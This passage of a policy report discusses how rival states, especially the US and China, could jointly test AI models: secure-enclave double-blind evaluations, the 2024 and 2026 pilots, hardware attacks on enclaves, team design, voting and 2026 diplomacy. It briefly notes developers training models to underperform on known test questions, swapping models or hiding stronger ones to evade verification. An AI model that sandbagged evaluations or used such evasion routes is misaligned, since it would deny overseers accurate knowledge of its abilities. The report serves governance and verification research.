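If N is 1,000 and c is 300, the host starts with 700 bubbles and the inspector counts about 1,000. Every other detector should also contain about 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the warhead from the count. A fake that let through enough neutrons for 400 bubbles would give a count of 1,100.

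A dishonest host might prepare the detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets, and the inspector decides at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object being checked. A host who had matched one set to a fake would have a 50% chance of getting away with it. After five rounds, the inspector would have caught him with probability

1 − 0.5^5 = 97%

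The test therefore reveals nothing if the host is honest, but if the host presents a fake, it may reveal how the fake differs from a real warhead. The Princeton team compared patterns of metal cubes, not warheads, and no rival government took part. The method also requires a reference warhead known to be genuine, so it does not solve the initialisation problem.

### Confidential computing

For AI models, the closest thing to an information barrier is confidential computing, which uses special chips to run a program in a sealed part of a computer called a secure enclave. Even the computer's owner should not be able to see inside. The procedure has five main steps:

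1. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. The chip signs a hash of the software it is running. Each party compares it with the hash of the software it has agreed to, a check called attestation.
4. If the hashes match, the developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
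5. The enclave runs the code that both parties have approved, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

Because the questions stay hidden, the developer cannot train a model to underperform on them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out this risk.

Another advantage, according to Harack (2026) in *AI Verification*, is that both sides can inspect a program to make sure it remembers nothing it should not, which nobody can do with a human inspector. This would address one of the worst problems with national evaluators, whose staff cannot forget what they have seen.

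### The OpenMined pilot and the Google test

OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that writes software for sharing private data, tried the method in 2024 with staff from Britain's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of its own models, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset in place of its secret tests. Each side also provided a fake version of its material so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real version. Both sides then read and approved the code.

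The process took about 28 minutes, of which computation took only 71 seconds. People spent the rest preparing and approving a test of five questions, so a serious evaluation might take days of negotiation. The researcher could also see how the model was built, which was harmless with GPT-2 but would be a serious problem with a secret model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not protect real secrets on both sides. Harack's view that the same approach "could be applied at scale today" therefore seems too optimistic.

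Google announced a more realistic test on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was a commercial product with secret weights. AVERI, a non-profit research institute, tested it with unpublished questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore. A government evaluator has therefore now tested a company's proprietary model without showing the company its questions.

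| | 2024 pilot | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, secret weights |
| Questions | Five rows of a public dataset | Private questions from MLCommons and Singapore |
| Hidden from the evaluator | The weights, in principle, but not the model's design | The weights and some of the code |
| Hidden from the developer | The questions, in principle | The questions and the model's answers |
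| Whom the evaluator had to trust | AMD, NVIDIA and the attestation services | Intel, NVIDIA and Google |

Some of Google's code was secret too. The software lets a party hide code that uses only approved functions that cannot send data out. But Google would have had to rewrite much of its system to meet this condition, so it left some code that nobody else could inspect. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say in *Double Blind Evals* that AVERI knowingly accepted this. They published no scores, so the test shows that the procedure can work but not how safe the model is.

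The 2026 test also ran on a single NVIDIA chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model with a terabyte of weights would need at least 13 such chips. Spreading a model over many chips creates new risks, because the timing of messages between the chips can reveal something about the model's design.

As with other secret tests, Google could not have challenged a bad score, because it saw neither the questions nor the answers. An enclave can show that the agreed software ran, but not that the questions were fair or that the evaluator marked the answers honestly.

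### Trusting the chip maker

Confidential computing relies on the chip maker and the owner of the computer not working together against the user. In the 2026 test, Google developed the model, owned the computers and signed the attestation. AVERI had little reason to fear that Google would cheat in a demonstration, but American inspectors would have more reason to fear cheating by a Chinese company that did all three.

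The chipmakers' nationality makes this worse. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, and if American intelligence obtained the secret numbers in their chips, it could forge the signature of a genuine enclave. A Chinese developer might then unknowingly send its model's weights to the NSA. Using Chinese chips would give the Americans the same worry. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but notes that it was not designed to withstand a determined attack by a great power.

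A state hosting an inspection could also open up the computer, and chip makers generally do not promise protection against someone who can do that. In October 2025, American researchers built a device for less than $1,000 that reads the data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract the keys that Intel's chips use for attestation.

Ordinary mistakes are a problem too. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues found in an audit of a system that Meta built to process WhatsApp users' data in enclaves. Meta completely fixed 16 before launch, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Meta wanted its system to be secure and acted on the findings, but a hostile host might look for such flaws and conceal them.

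### Tests between American and Chinese government bodies

As of June 2026, NIST's list of the American center's work included the two joint tests with Britain and evaluations of DeepSeek's models, but no joint test with a Chinese government body. China did not take part in the network's third exercise, although Mandarin was one of the languages used.

The center has started work on confidential testing. It signed a research agreement with OpenMined to run evaluations that protect both developers' models and other people's data, and NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards. China would not have to accept those standards, but its engineers could try OpenMined's main software because it is public.

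The United States and the Soviet Union ran a joint trial in 1988, when they were still adversaries. They had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because of doubts about verification. In August and September 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure the size of a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The treaty came into force in 1990, with much stronger rules for verification. The size of an explosion is a single number, and it reveals far less about a weapon than a thorough test reveals about an AI model.

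## How rival states could test an AI model together

A government deciding whether to let foreigners test an unreleased AI model would want to know who employs the testers, who gives them orders and who keeps the data. Researchers have designed several systems for verifying compliance with an agreement on AI, but they have written much more about chips and data centres than about these questions.

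### Staff and secrets in five proposals

The least disruptive plan relies on existing national evaluators. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty under which a network of national institutes would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to pause the model's development. An institute may get deep access only to models built in its own country, so each would probably have to accept the others' results. China would then rely on an American institute's finding that an American model was safe. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might inspect computing facilities to reduce suspicion. They do not discuss which countries the inspectors would come from, who would hold the test data or how the institutes would settle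 a disagreement.

If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes a new agency to do the work. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The agency's own officials would inspect suspicious sites, and both the inspected government and the one that requested the inspection would have to approve the team. Inspectors could share only information relevant to the treaty. For medium-sized training runs, governments would have to give the agency the training code, supervised access to the data and, on request, copies of the model. The agency would keep this material secret unless it found a violation, in which case it would give every party enough information to judge for itself.

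The *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The models in the agency's files would therefore be fairly small, but the files would still attract spies. The articles on the agency's structure and inspections contain no rule about the inspectors' nationality or about staff lent by governments. Article VII notes that the agency's checks on chips should not expose military secrets or users' data, but leaves the methods for ensuring this to later work.

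In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues pay more attention to what a human tester might remember. Their "assessor" would work in a neutral country, in a data centre that both sides had inspected and continued to monitor. The inspected state would have to approve everything the assessor saw. The assessor could send out only a yes or no to each question, perhaps by raising a flag visible from outside the building. Afterwards, the assessor might have to stay out of government and AI company jobs for several years. In extreme cases, the assessor might spend years in isolation, which Harack and colleagues admit would be unworkable in most situations. They take no position on whether an international body should run the system.

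Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also consider isolating inspectors by having them live on site with little contact with home. For model evaluations, they suggest that international inspectors could watch the developer's researchers run the tests. Because people may not trust a foreign government's staff, rivals could instead build an "evaluations bot" together, an AI system that would test the model for them. Nobody yet knows whether such a system would be competent and hard to fool. In discussing evaluations, Scher and Thiergart do not say who would employ the human inspectors.

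*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, drawing on interviews with 18 experts. Three use hardware, and the others use national intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with developers' staff. Computers that both sides had physically secured could analyse the sensitive data. Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably get around the hardware checks until the technology improves considerably. The human checks could start sooner, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

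Several of these proposals include a computing site that both rivals trust. Their agreement counts for less as evidence because Aaron Scher and one of Baker's co-authors, Miles Brundage, also helped write the report by Harack and colleagues.

### From the choice of a team to a dispute

Suppose the United States and China agree not to release any model that can break into a power grid's control system without human help. An American company and a Chinese company each have a new model to test. Nobody has run a joint test like this, so the procedure has to combine parts of these proposals with methods that earlier inspectorates used.

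The US and Chinese governments would each worry that the other's testers also worked for an intelligence agency, such as the NSA or China's Ministry of State Security. Letting each government approve every tester, as in the draft from If Anyone Builds It, addresses that worry but also lets a government reject the best testers. Giving each government a fixed number of refusals, to be used before anyone knows which models will be tested, would limit this problem. The same team should test both countries' models, because if each country's experts tested only the other's model, different results might just mean that one group had tried harder.

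The governments would find it harder to agree on the tests. Each knows roughly what its own model can do and would prefer tasks that only the other side's model can complete. Each would also fear that the questions might leak. Harack and colleagues recommend an open testing system with secret questions. But a tester can use a secret question to spy, for instance by checking whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. Limiting the answers to yes or no does not prevent this, because 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish between

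2^20 = 1,048,576 possibilities

The two governments could publish a description of the tasks and the scoring, and each write half the tasks. A reviewer from a third country could read all the tasks to check that they concerned only power grids. Each side would also publish a hash of its tasks before the test, so that others could later verify that the tasks had not been changed.

They would have to fix the number of attempts too. If a model has a 2% chance of breaking in each time it tries, the chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is

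1 − 0.98^n

If a model has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, the chance of seeing at least one success is 64% in 50 attempts and 95% in 150. A team could therefore honestly report different results for two equally dangerous models if it gave one 50 attempts and the other 150.

The two sides could inspect the test harness together, as with the cameras under the Open Skies Treaty. This would help with the host's fear that the harness records too much and the visitors' fear that it limits the model's performance. The computer needs inspecting too, and each side would want to be the last to examine it. Harack and colleagues propose a building where both sides examine the equipment at the same time. This should end the argument about who goes last, if each side is skilled enough to notice what the other is doing.

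Next, the visitors would want to confirm they were testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a hash of the weights and code used in the test with a hash of the version the company later releases. Testers could also repeat some tasks through the company's public service. These checks might expose a simple substitution, but today's chips may not be secure enough to stop a determined state from faking the match.

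Joint tests would not reveal a stronger model that a company had kept for itself. To find one, the parties would depend partly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Combining several checks makes cheating harder to hide. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheat who could evade one check 20% of the time and another 5% of the time would evade both only 1% of the time. This assumes that the checks are independent, which whistleblowing and interviews may not be, since a company that hid a project from most of its staff would weaken both.

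The host would most fear theft of the weights. In a neutral data centre, nothing would go in or out without both governments' consent, and each government might keep the right to wipe the machines. However, the companies would have to send their weights abroad, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge security problems with no publicly known robust solution. For a first test, keeping each model on its developer's own computers would probably be more realistic, though this would give the visitors less control.

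During the test, people from both sides would sit at each terminal. The developers should switch off the models' safeguards so that the testers would not have to learn how to defeat them. The government whose model went first might worry that its rival would see the result and withdraw. The team could therefore give the American model half the tasks, give the Chinese model all of them, and then finish testing the American one, so that neither side would ever be more than half a test ahead.

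Scher and Thiergart point out that a thorough evaluation may require retraining the model or examining its internal workings. A rival would probably refuse such access at first. If the model then failed every task, that would show only that the testers had not found the ability with limited access, and the announcement should include this limitation.

Each government would also worry about how the other might present the result. Lutnick's comments on DeepSeek show how easily a politician can turn test scores into a boast. The two governments should therefore agree beforehand on wording such as "The model broke into the simulated grid at least once in 150 attempts," and announce both results together.

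Keeping the full record is riskier than publishing that sentence, because a record of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. Both countries could hold encrypted copies, with the key split among the two governments and a neutral body so that any two could open the record. If opening it required all three, the accused government could block access. Harack and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with shared keys for controlling AI chips.

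Suppose the team reports that the Chinese model broke in once, and China replies that the task contained an accidental hint. The If Anyone Builds It draft gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, after which the complaining government can take the matter to the agency's council. In this case, the keyholders could open the record and let experts from both sides replay the attack. If the experts still disagreed, the team could give the model new tasks of the same kind.

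The company should not release the model until the dispute is settled, or China would gain by prolonging it. But a false accusation would then be an easy way to delay a competitor, so the agreement should set a deadline for the final decision.

A government might also refuse to cooperate at any point. Baker and colleagues note that other parties could treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or only as a breach of procedure. The second approach seems wiser, since Iraq may have obstructed inspectors to protect Saddam Hussein rather than to hide weapons.

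### Four ways to divide the work

A mixed team is only one of the ways in which rivals could organise such a test.

| Arrangement | Who gives the orders | Who keeps the data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side tests the other | The testers' government | The testers' government | Each government learns the most about its rival's model |
| Mixed team | Both governments | Both, or neither without the other | The team may be unable to reach a decision |
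| Third country leads | The third country's government | The third country | Few countries have both the skill and the trust of both sides |
| International employees lead, and national institutes supply tools | An international body | The international body | It takes years to build and depends on tools made by the rivals |

Mutual testing makes a clearance more convincing because each government gets its information from people who share its fears. Members of the Financial Action Task Force already examine one another's defences against money laundering in a similar way. However, those examiners review laws and institutions, whereas a visiting AI tester could learn how a competitor's best product works.

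On a mixed team, each government's experts can watch the other's, and both groups leave with the same record. This makes cheating harder than under mutual testing but does little to prevent spying, because both groups see both models.

Involving a third country could reduce the number of Americans and Chinese in the room. Britain has the skill, but it shares intelligence with the United States. Singapore might be easier for Beijing to accept, and its institute has already led part of a joint exercise and helped to test a Google model confidentially. But Singapore belongs to a network of evaluators that includes the United States and not China, and both countries would put pressure on it. Harack and colleagues argue that hosting the testing site would give a neutral country little power over the rivals. They also suggest several sites in different countries, so that no host could win concessions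 by threatening to close its site.

UNSCOM's trouble with staff lent by governments suggests that international employees would be best placed to keep the records. They could run AISI's Inspect software with tasks from the American center and simulated networks from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Experts from all three institutes could check one another's contributions without access to the tested models. This seems the best of the four arrangements for a lasting agreement, but it would not be ready in time for a first trial, so the rivals would probably have to start with a mixed team.

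### Who decides when the testers disagree

A team might have two American members, two Chinese members and one from a third country. If each pair votes as its government wishes and decisions need only three votes, the fifth member decides every dispute between the two sides.

The team is then no more reliable than that one person. If she is right 80% of the time, so is the team. By contrast, if all five judged independently and each was right 80% of the time, the majority would be right with probability

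10 × 0.8^3 × 0.2^2 + 5 × 0.8^4 × 0.2 + 0.8^5 = 94%

Voting by national loyalty would therefore waste the benefit of having five experts and make the fifth member an obvious target for bribes and threats. If Washington and Beijing both wanted to clear two dangerous models, they could outvote her four to one.

Requiring a unanimous vote, or even four votes out of five, would give each rival a veto. The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the vote fails. If a company may release its model unless the team finds a violation, the accused government can block every finding against it. If the company must wait until the team clears the model, the accusing government can keep a competitor's product off the market indefinitely.

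The draft from If Anyone Builds It lets a majority of a 15-member council approve inspections, so no single member can veto them. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and China, would each hold a seat. But the inspected government must also approve the inspectors, so it could regain much of that veto by rejecting them one after another. The agency would keep lists of approved inspectors, but these would help only if governments could not remove names after an inspection had been called.

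A joint test could avoid some of these problems if the parties made most of the decisions beforehand. They could require unanimous agreement on the tasks, the harness and the number of attempts, because neither government can yet be sure which model those choices will hurt. After that, the finding should depend on whether the model got into the simulated grid, not on a vote. A majority could still settle smaller questions, such as whether an interrupted attempt counts, and any member who disagreed could attach a technical dissent.

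### What the testers would take home

A tester who watches a model break into a simulated power grid may learn how to attack a real one. The parties could build the simulation from invented software with planted flaws, so the exact method would not work anywhere else. But general techniques would carry over, and success against invented software is weaker evidence that the model could endanger real grids.

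The testers could also let the harness score most attempts automatically and watch only a random sample. If someone had rigged 20 of the 150 attempts, a sample of 15 would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. The testers would still have to recognise the rigging. They would also learn less about why the model failed, which could stop them from finding a better way to bring out its abilities.

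The testers' own governments would want to know what they had seen. Isolating testers for years would deter most good candidates, and banning them from government jobs would not stop them from sharing information privately. Harack and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, giving testers the most sensitive work early in their contracts and less sensitive work later. Since AI secrets become outdated quickly, a tester who spent her last year on routine work would know fewer current secrets when she left. Each government should still assume that the other side's testers will report everything they see, and show them only what it could accept the other government learning.

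The shortage of experts without a national employer is harder to overcome. Specialists from the rival institutes could write the tasks without entering the room, leaving less for neutral staff to do. But good testers change their prompts and tools as they see how a model responds, so a neutral official following written instructions might miss an ability a specialist would have found. The evaluations bot that Scher and Thiergart describe might eventually do this work, but the people best able to build it also mostly work for the rival governments and their companies. Until neutral staff have enough experience, a thorough test would need some testers employed by a rival state.

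## What governments have said and done about mutual AI testing

The United States and China spent much of 2026 arranging to talk about AI, and by November an American minister expected the talks to cover how to test models before release. Neither government has publicly offered to let the other's testers examine an unreleased model.

Conduct is the best evidence of what the two governments might accept, because acting usually requires them to give something up. Written commitments are weaker evidence, though other governments can hold a president to their wording. Speeches are the weakest, because a president gives up almost nothing by making one, as with cheap talk in Crawford and Sobel's theory. In 2026, the most encouraging evidence came from speeches, the written commitments were vague, and much of the conduct was discouraging.

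### The talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China's State Council described an "in-depth, professional and constructive exchange of views", but the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus (2024). When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

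The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the AI talks in 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The two countries' trade negotiators, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, lead the new dialogue. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, said they held a first session during trade talks in September. Bessent's role makes some sense because his department is one of the three that Trump put in charge of testing models' hacking abilities in June. But the arrangement exposes the AI talks to tariff disputes, and in September the two sides extended their trade truce by only two months.

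Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of the agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes both. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council used almost the same words. Neither passage mentions testing or verification. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count.

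The American and Chinese accounts differed on a small point, the name for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and the Chinese account kept the term "AI". Because the accounts differ even on a name, an American claim that China has accepted inspection would need a Chinese text to support it.

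On 10 November, Bessent said the US and China expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was one government's expectation, and it is unclear whether the exchange took place. In the Chinese account of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for "communication and coordination" to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, as HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* reported. The governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

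The next day Bessent announced a more specific result. He told CNBC the presidents had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

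Their governments were less friendly. Two weeks before Xi's visit, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. CAISSI is part of that department. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that a spying allegation involving Nvidia's former chief executive added to the tension around the summit. China denies the allegation.

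Despite this, the two governments might still agree to mutual testing. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections in 1987 while they were still arming against each other. But a Chinese official deciding whether to admit American testers would probably give more weight to the chip restrictions than to Bessent's remarks.

Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) gives the dates as 14 and 15 December. As host, the United States has cut the group's 16 working groups to four tracks and emphasised deregulation and innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. It has also not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026), which cites Reuters. That makes the summit an unpromising setting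 for Andy Burnham's proposal for an AI agreement with independent verification.

### Trump and Xi on international rules

Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI." He also said the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", which people had to manage carefully (The Daily Jagran, 2026).

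These remarks may leave room for a deal with China alone, since "globalist" suggests an objection to worldwide bodies. However, "anything to control" would also cover limits in a bilateral treaty. Trump's June order kept early access to American models voluntary, so compulsory testing by foreigners would reverse his policy as well as contradict his remarks. His new Super Intelligence Force could still recommend a change.

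Xi sounds more cooperative, but the cooperation he describes would also serve Chinese interests. In July he called AI development a "symphony of international cooperation" and urged countries to use open-source AI. He later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of large emerging economies. Sharing technology helps a country that is behind, and it doesn't require China to admit anyone to its laboratories.

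Xi's call for coordination also has not come with a promise to slow down. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). That is Trump's account of China's view. Xi himself spoke at the White House about developing AI for good and keeping it under human control.

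The two governments also disagree about who should oversee AI internationally. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that the United Nations should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China took the same position in Geneva in 2024. If both governments mean what they say, Washington would find it hard to accept a UN inspectorate, while a mixed American and Chinese team would at least not conflict with Trump's objection to global bodies.

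### Exchanging test methods and admitting inspectors

If American officials told their Chinese counterparts how many attempts to give a model at each hacking task, they would reveal something about how Americans test, but nothing about any unreleased American model. Each country would then test its own models and have to trust the results the other reported.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes an older case of such sharing. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that stop people from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. American officials wanted Soviet weapons to be safer, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Sharing the designs did not require either side to inspect the other's weapons.

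Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* applies the same logic to the present talks. It recommends exchanging testing protocols through what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which neither country makes its own testing or restraint conditional on the other's. This makes talks much easier, because a country that would test its models anyway loses little if the other cheats. The talks could also succeed without solving the problem of verification.

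The choice of topics has a similar effect. Tsinghua CISS, the page of Tsinghua University's security centre, describes misuse by non-state actors as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Bessent has also mentioned the spread of cyber and biological weapons to such groups, along with AI agents that nobody can control. Washington and Beijing both oppose terrorists, so they can share warnings about them without first checking each other's laboratories.

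The table sets out how much more each further step would require.

| Step | What a government would give up | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss risks | Very little | Both governments agreed to it in writing |
| Exchange testing methods | Some expertise | Bessent expected it |
| Exchange results on unreleased models | Knowledge of its developers' progress | Absent from both September accounts |
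| Let the rival run or watch tests | Some of the developers' secrets | Absent from both September accounts |
| Let inspectors search for hidden models | Control over access to its laboratories and data centres | Absent from both accounts, and hard to square with Trump's speech |

### Where researchers think rivals could cooperate

Bucknall and colleagues assessed the risks of each kind of cooperation more systematically. They reviewed why rivals have worked together on sensitive technologies and examined American and Chinese cooperation on AI. They then judged four areas of safety research by whether working together would make AI more dangerous everywhere, help the rival more, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm. The table summarizes their answers.

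| Area | More dangerous AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Mostly unlikely | Often avoidable | Possible, for example about chips | A rival could plant a hidden flaw |
| Shared protocols | Unlikely | Minimal risk | Avoidable | Little direct risk, but states may bend standards to suit themselves |
| Shared infrastructure | Possible, but perhaps a small effect | Unlikely to go unnoticed | Depends on the system | Misuse or tampering |
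| Evaluations | Unlikely directly | Possible, if they share ways to improve performance | Likely for subjects such as hacking | Small for shared questions, larger for joint tests |

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification research and writing shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They were mainly judging joint research into verification methods, which is less intrusive than verifying an actual agreement. Engineers from both countries could design a way to prove how much computing power a training run used without giving each other access to a real data centre. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors inside one could learn about its hardware and weaknesses.

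They also explain that evaluations are difficult because a technique that brings out a model's most dangerous abilities can make the model more useful, so sharing it may help a rival's developers. They suggest that rivals could start with less sensitive subjects, such as whether models give false or biased answers. That would be sensible for a first exercise, but a treaty on dangerous capabilities would need tests on the subjects they suggest avoiding. The exchange Bessent expects could likewise cover only general protocols and leave out the most important methods.

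The paper's judgements are reasoned opinions rather than measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues call their list of areas incomplete. Bucknall and the 21 colleagues all gave affiliations outside China. Two of them, Ben Harack and Robert Trager, also helped write one of the proposals for joint testing, so the paper and that proposal are not independent support for the same idea. Like Baker and colleagues' interviews with experts, the paper is better evidence of what is technically sensible than of what either government would accept.

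In unofficial talks, Chinese scientists have supported research on verification. The scientists in these talks can advise their governments but can't make commitments for them. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists called for funds to develop verification methods that protect privacy. They wanted governments to be able to check developers' test results first, and perhaps other governments' claims later. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of Bucknall's co-authors, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University.

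Academic cooperation is more encouraging. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, and Bucknall and colleagues report that it has kept that position. If the two governments ever want a joint team, some of its members may already have worked together. But co-authors of a public paper seldom have to show each other an unreleased model.

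### Countries that might host or mediate

Singapore has done the most relevant technical work of the likely hosts. Its AI Verify Foundation built Moonshot, a testing platform that the evaluators' network used alongside Britain's Inspect in its pilot exercise. In 2025 Singapore also hosted a conference for American, Chinese and other scientists to agree on priorities for AI safety research. This showed that it can bring both sides together for technical work, but guarding two great powers' models would be much riskier for a small country than hosting a conference.

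Switzerland has experience as a venue, including for the 2024 talks in Geneva. It would still have to find people able to supervise the testing.

Britain has AI testers and some contact with the Chinese authorities. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, officials from China's internet regulator and from the British department that runs AISI took part in talks on AI between the two countries. Both sides supported "practical cooperation" and agreed to keep talking. They discussed opportunities, challenges and policies, which is evidence that Beijing will listen to British officials, but not that it would accept their findings about a Chinese model.

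India has a strong interest in access to advanced AI, but it prefers flexible arrangements to strict, uniform international rules, according to The Daily Jagran. It might therefore be more willing to mediate than to help enforce a treaty.

### How an incident could change the two governments' positions

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren argue that American and Chinese officials can keep a dialogue going if it is regular, narrow and useful to both sides. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. But political support for a dialogue can disappear in a crisis, when the dialogue is most useful. In August 2022, China cancelled meetings under the agreement in protest at Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

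A crisis can also bring rivals closer. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The Soviet Union had offered up to three a year, while the United States wanted seven. Another 25 years passed before each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site.

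The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 had a similarly mixed effect. Within six months, governments had adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents, and the Soviet Union signed it, but the convention did not give foreign inspectors the right to enter civilian reactors.

A serious AI incident might therefore lead Washington and Beijing to agree quickly on warning each other, but much more slowly on inspections. The effect would also depend on whose model caused the incident. If American investigators blamed a Chinese model, Beijing might fear that inspectors were coming to collect evidence against it. Each government would have a better reason to let the other inspect its models if an accident frightened both equally.
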